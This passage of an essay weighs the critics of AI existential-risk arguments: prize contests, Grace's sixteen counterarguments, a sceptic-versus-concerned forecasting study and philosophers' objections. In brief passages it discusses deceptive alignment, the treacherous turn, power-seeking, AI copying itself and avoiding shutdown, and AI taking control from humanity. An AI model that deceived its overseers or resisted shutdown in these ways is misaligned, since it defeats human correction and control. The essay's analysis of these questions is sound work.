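Hardly anyone fully passes all three tests. People who have studied AI risk for years have usually been paid to do it, and outsiders have little reason to read 50 pages about it. A stake in the outcome is less of a problem when the person who has it argues against their own interest. Garfinkel's career stood to gain if people took AI risk seriously, which makes his doubts more credible. By the time he appeared on Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and was working out how to expand it. In that interview, he singled out AI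 systems getting out of control as the danger that people today might most plausibly be able to influence. He may be right, but his job makes this weaker evidence than his earlier doubts.

### Why doubters did not engage

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a LessWrong reply, said there were no good critics because doubters such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, found the arguments so obviously wrong that they saw no point in doing more than saying so. Ng and LeCun were clearly competent to judge the arguments, but they had not read them closely. They also had a stake, since they had spent their careers developing the technology.

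Garfinkel counted critics' unease as some evidence of a flaw in the argument, even when their objections were weak. But readers can't learn from a flat dismissal which step of the argument to check.

A commenter under the LessWrong reply wrote that a serious critic would need to know the arguments of *Superintelligence* well, be serious about solving the problem, and expect to have to defend or revise the criticism later. To explain the second requirement, the commenter said that if we knew aliens would arrive in 30 years, we wouldn't just shrug because we couldn't think of anything useful to do. That requirement partly assumes what is in dispute, because a critic may doubt that anything dangerous is coming. It is fairer to apply it to someone like Hanson, who thought it was too early to put much effort into the problem and could reasonably be asked how long to wait.

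Critics also had trouble getting replies. One, who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces about AI doom, said the lack of counter-criticism was frustrating. A participant sympathized, looked up the most recent of those essays, and found their own old comment apologizing for not having commented.

Another reader asked when a failure to find knowledgeable critics should count in favour of an argument. That depends on how many people have looked. Suppose an argument has a flaw, and each competent reader has a 5% chance of finding it and writing it up. If a hundred people read it independently, the chance that none of them does so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If only three read it, the chance is 86%, so their silence is very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

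### Paying people to disagree

The Future Fund (2022) offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. For each main question, such as the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, it published its current answer and the higher and lower thresholds that would significantly alter its thinking. Open Philanthropy had set no such thresholds for its own reports. Entrants could also win by showing that the risk was higher than the fund believed, so they didn't have to be sceptics.

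The contest didn't last long enough to show whether this would work. The money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) described having spent a couple of weeks researching the arguments from first principles and planning to spend another five weeks on an entry.

Open Philanthropy (2023) presented its contest as a successor to the Future Fund's, with much smaller prizes. It ran the contest partly in the hope that people would publish work they had begun for the earlier one. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions, six of which shared $225,000.

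| Prize | Winner | Claim | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Markets aren't expecting advanced AI, aligned or unaligned, in the next 30 years | When it will arrive |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment | The sudden jump |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real goals during training, is less than 1% likely by default | The treacherous turn |
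| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Classes of comparable events can supply starting probabilities for an AI catastrophe | The overall risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably existentially safe | Whether training produces dangerous goals |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts need to allow for uncertainty about the numbers that go into them | The overall risk |

Several of these critiques address steps that Open Philanthropy's early reports did not examine. Pope examined the comparison with human evolution, which Garfinkel had wanted someone to work out. An invented example shows why Bates's subject matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each has a chance of either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. Using the average of 50% for each gives a risk of 25%. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. These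 also average 25%, but in three of the four cases the risk is below 10%, which makes it more valuable to find out which case we are in.

Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and that a clear argument could still be useful even if the judges rejected its conclusion. The announcement didn't report that any entry had changed the funder's views or grants.

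The prize money was also modest. The whole fund was about a third of one percent of Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2021, and Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the fund as spending on risks from AI. With 135 entries, the average entrant could expect about $1,700, or about $240 a week for the seven weeks of work Arel had planned. A good writer had better odds, but the contest gave a specialist with no interest in the subject little reason to take it up.

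### Grace's sixteen gaps

Katja Grace, who worked on AI risk herself, had criticized the case for a sudden jump in AI capabilities years earlier. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reduced the argument to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and the future will then very likely be bad. AI Impacts (2022) introduced her piece as a list of sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument.

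Grace's first objection is that "goal-directed" may change its meaning between the first two steps. A system that always does whatever best serves its goal has a reason to take control of almost everything, but companies may want a much milder kind of goal-directedness. Grace imagined a range of thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on and off, a better one also controls the windows, and the most extreme builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. She thought a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. If the extreme kind of system is also hard to use safely, customers have a reason to prefer the milder kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

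She also questioned how closely an AI's values have to match ours. People's values differ, so a small mismatch needn't be a disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could ruin the future. Grace compared this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do. She allowed that the comparison fails if a system only pretends to share our values until it is free to act, a possibility Wheaton and Cotra argued about in more detail.

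Grace described what the world might look like if each gap mattered, so readers can compare her objections with what happens. In one of these worlds, most demand is for systems like GPT that transform an input without pursuing a goal. Some developers soon tried to build systems that do pursue goals. Bales and colleagues cite Auto-GPT, which added internet access to ChatGPT for this purpose. This counts against the hope that nobody would want such systems, though a milder kind of goal may still be enough for most customers.

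In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) gave Grace's list a point-by-point reply, which earlier critics had often lacked. Jenner and Treutlein argued that existing work already answered her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoided them. However, they didn't discuss in detail how hard alignment is or whether people other than longtermists would solve it anyway, both of which a donor or a biologist choosing between causes needs to know.

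Grace passes the test of competence, and she was arguing against her own field's interest. But she said that she had not reviewed the literature and that other writers might already have filled the gaps she saw. The prize also drew other critics. The AI Alignment Forum includes her list under the heading *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, along with a post by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess".

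### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute found people who came closer to passing all three tests. It works with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, who generally have no career in AI. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters and specialists spent four months discussing threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side changed the other's views much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Open Philanthropy, which hadn't paid for the tournament, gave the institute a $75,000 prize and called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. By then it had also recommended $6.3 million in grants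 for the institute's future research.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 tested whether more effort would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the organizers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

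| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
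| Year when AI will have displaced humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group changed their estimates more than the sceptics did, but not mainly because the sceptics persuaded them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started giving attention to AI risk after GPT-4 was released.

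Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought about what had happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps are much use for forecasting, so further reports like Carlsmith's were unlikely to persuade them. They were more willing to change their minds in response to a demonstration of dangerous abilities in a real system.

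One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers thought people probably treated this as a sign that their peers had learned something new. That is a reasonable inference, but it is also how information cascades start.

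The groups might have looked closer together if catastrophe had been defined more broadly. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse in which population or output stayed extremely low for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost all power to AI, which Carlsmith's argument would count as a catastrophe. One reader estimated that extinction made up about a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes, and found the focus on extinction misleading.

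Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. With only eleven people on each side, chosen because they disagreed, the medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general. But the project does count against the idea that anyone competent who reads the case closely will be convinced. The invented biologist with a 6% threshold would stay in biosecurity on the sceptics' figure and move to AI on the other group's, even after both sides had done the reading. (Several sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was far too high, so they weren't arguing for doing nothing.)

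### Academic philosophers

A few philosophers have criticized the arguments for AI risk. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, has been one of the most persistent. In *#18 David Thorstad*, he told Pierson and Gibert that he took a research post in 2020 at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has ties to effective altruism, and that his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He wrote papers on longtermism and came to oppose the movement's turn toward it, so the institute was paying one of the movement's best critics.

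His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes the idea that human-level AI would lead to a rapid explosion in ability. He has also criticized the arithmetic behind longtermism, including the way people overlook the dangers of later centuries. A simple model shows how much these matter. If humanity has a chance *r* of extinction in every century, the average number of centuries it will survive is

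(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20%, that is four centuries. Removing the risk for this century alone raises the average to 1/*r*, or five centuries. The gain is one century whatever *r* is, so in this model a higher risk doesn't make the work more valuable.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Humanity would then last 8,000 centuries on average, and removing this century's danger would raise that to 10,000, a gain of 2,000. Much of the enormous value that longtermists see in preventing extinction therefore depends on what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. He thinks this is too speculative. The claim that well-designed AI would itself make later centuries safe also needs an argument. Thorstad's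 point matters much more for the comparison between AI and malaria nets than for the biologist's choice between two existential risks.

He also told Pierson and Gibert that philanthropic money and media attention had pulled academic work on AI toward existential risk on a scale universities could hardly match. One of the hosts doubted this, having seen many new AI ethics jobs unrelated to existential risk. The hosts disclosed that a grant from an effective altruist funder had helped them start the podcast and said they had editorial independence.

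In a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales and his co-authors examine the argument that AI will seek power and the argument that human-level AI will bring rapid further progress. They warn readers to treat both as aiming "at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof", and they discuss several published critics. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous could also reflect on its goals, and so might not keep a harmful one. Bales and his co-authors reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their harmful goals. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its successor's goals.

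They also argue, much as Garfinkel did with aeroplanes, that what matters is whether seeking power would serve the goals that future systems actually have, which may not be typical of possible goals. They apply this to critics too. The academic J. Dmitri Gallow found that only some of the subgoals on Bostrom's list are useful for most goals, but he assumed that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, repeating the mistake that Garfinkel found in the classic argument.

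Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at criticism from outside this debate and reconstructed three popular objections, which they named the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They found that sceptics got plenty of space in the media but had published hardly any rigorous academic work. That is somewhat overstated, since the earlier survey includes a few such critics.

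According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and violations of privacy. Critics claim, among other things, that such talk increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings attracted investment, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

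The paper gives a useful answer to a common complaint, but the complaint is about the effects of discussing the risk. Even a complete refutation of it would not add support to the steps of the takeover argument. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he has a stake in the debate, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

### From arguments to observed behaviour

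The public case relies more than it did in 2019 on what existing AI systems do. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them where there were none. Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Official assessments, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also give governments and the public a source other than the movement's own writing. Observations like these show that some parts of the argument describe real problems, which is the kind of evidence the forecasting project's sceptics had asked for. The claim that AI systems could permanently take power from humanity still needs several further steps. Later evidence may show that the worry was right, but it can't show that an adviser in 2019 had good grounds for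 telling a biologist to switch, because advisers then had to rely on the reasons available to them.
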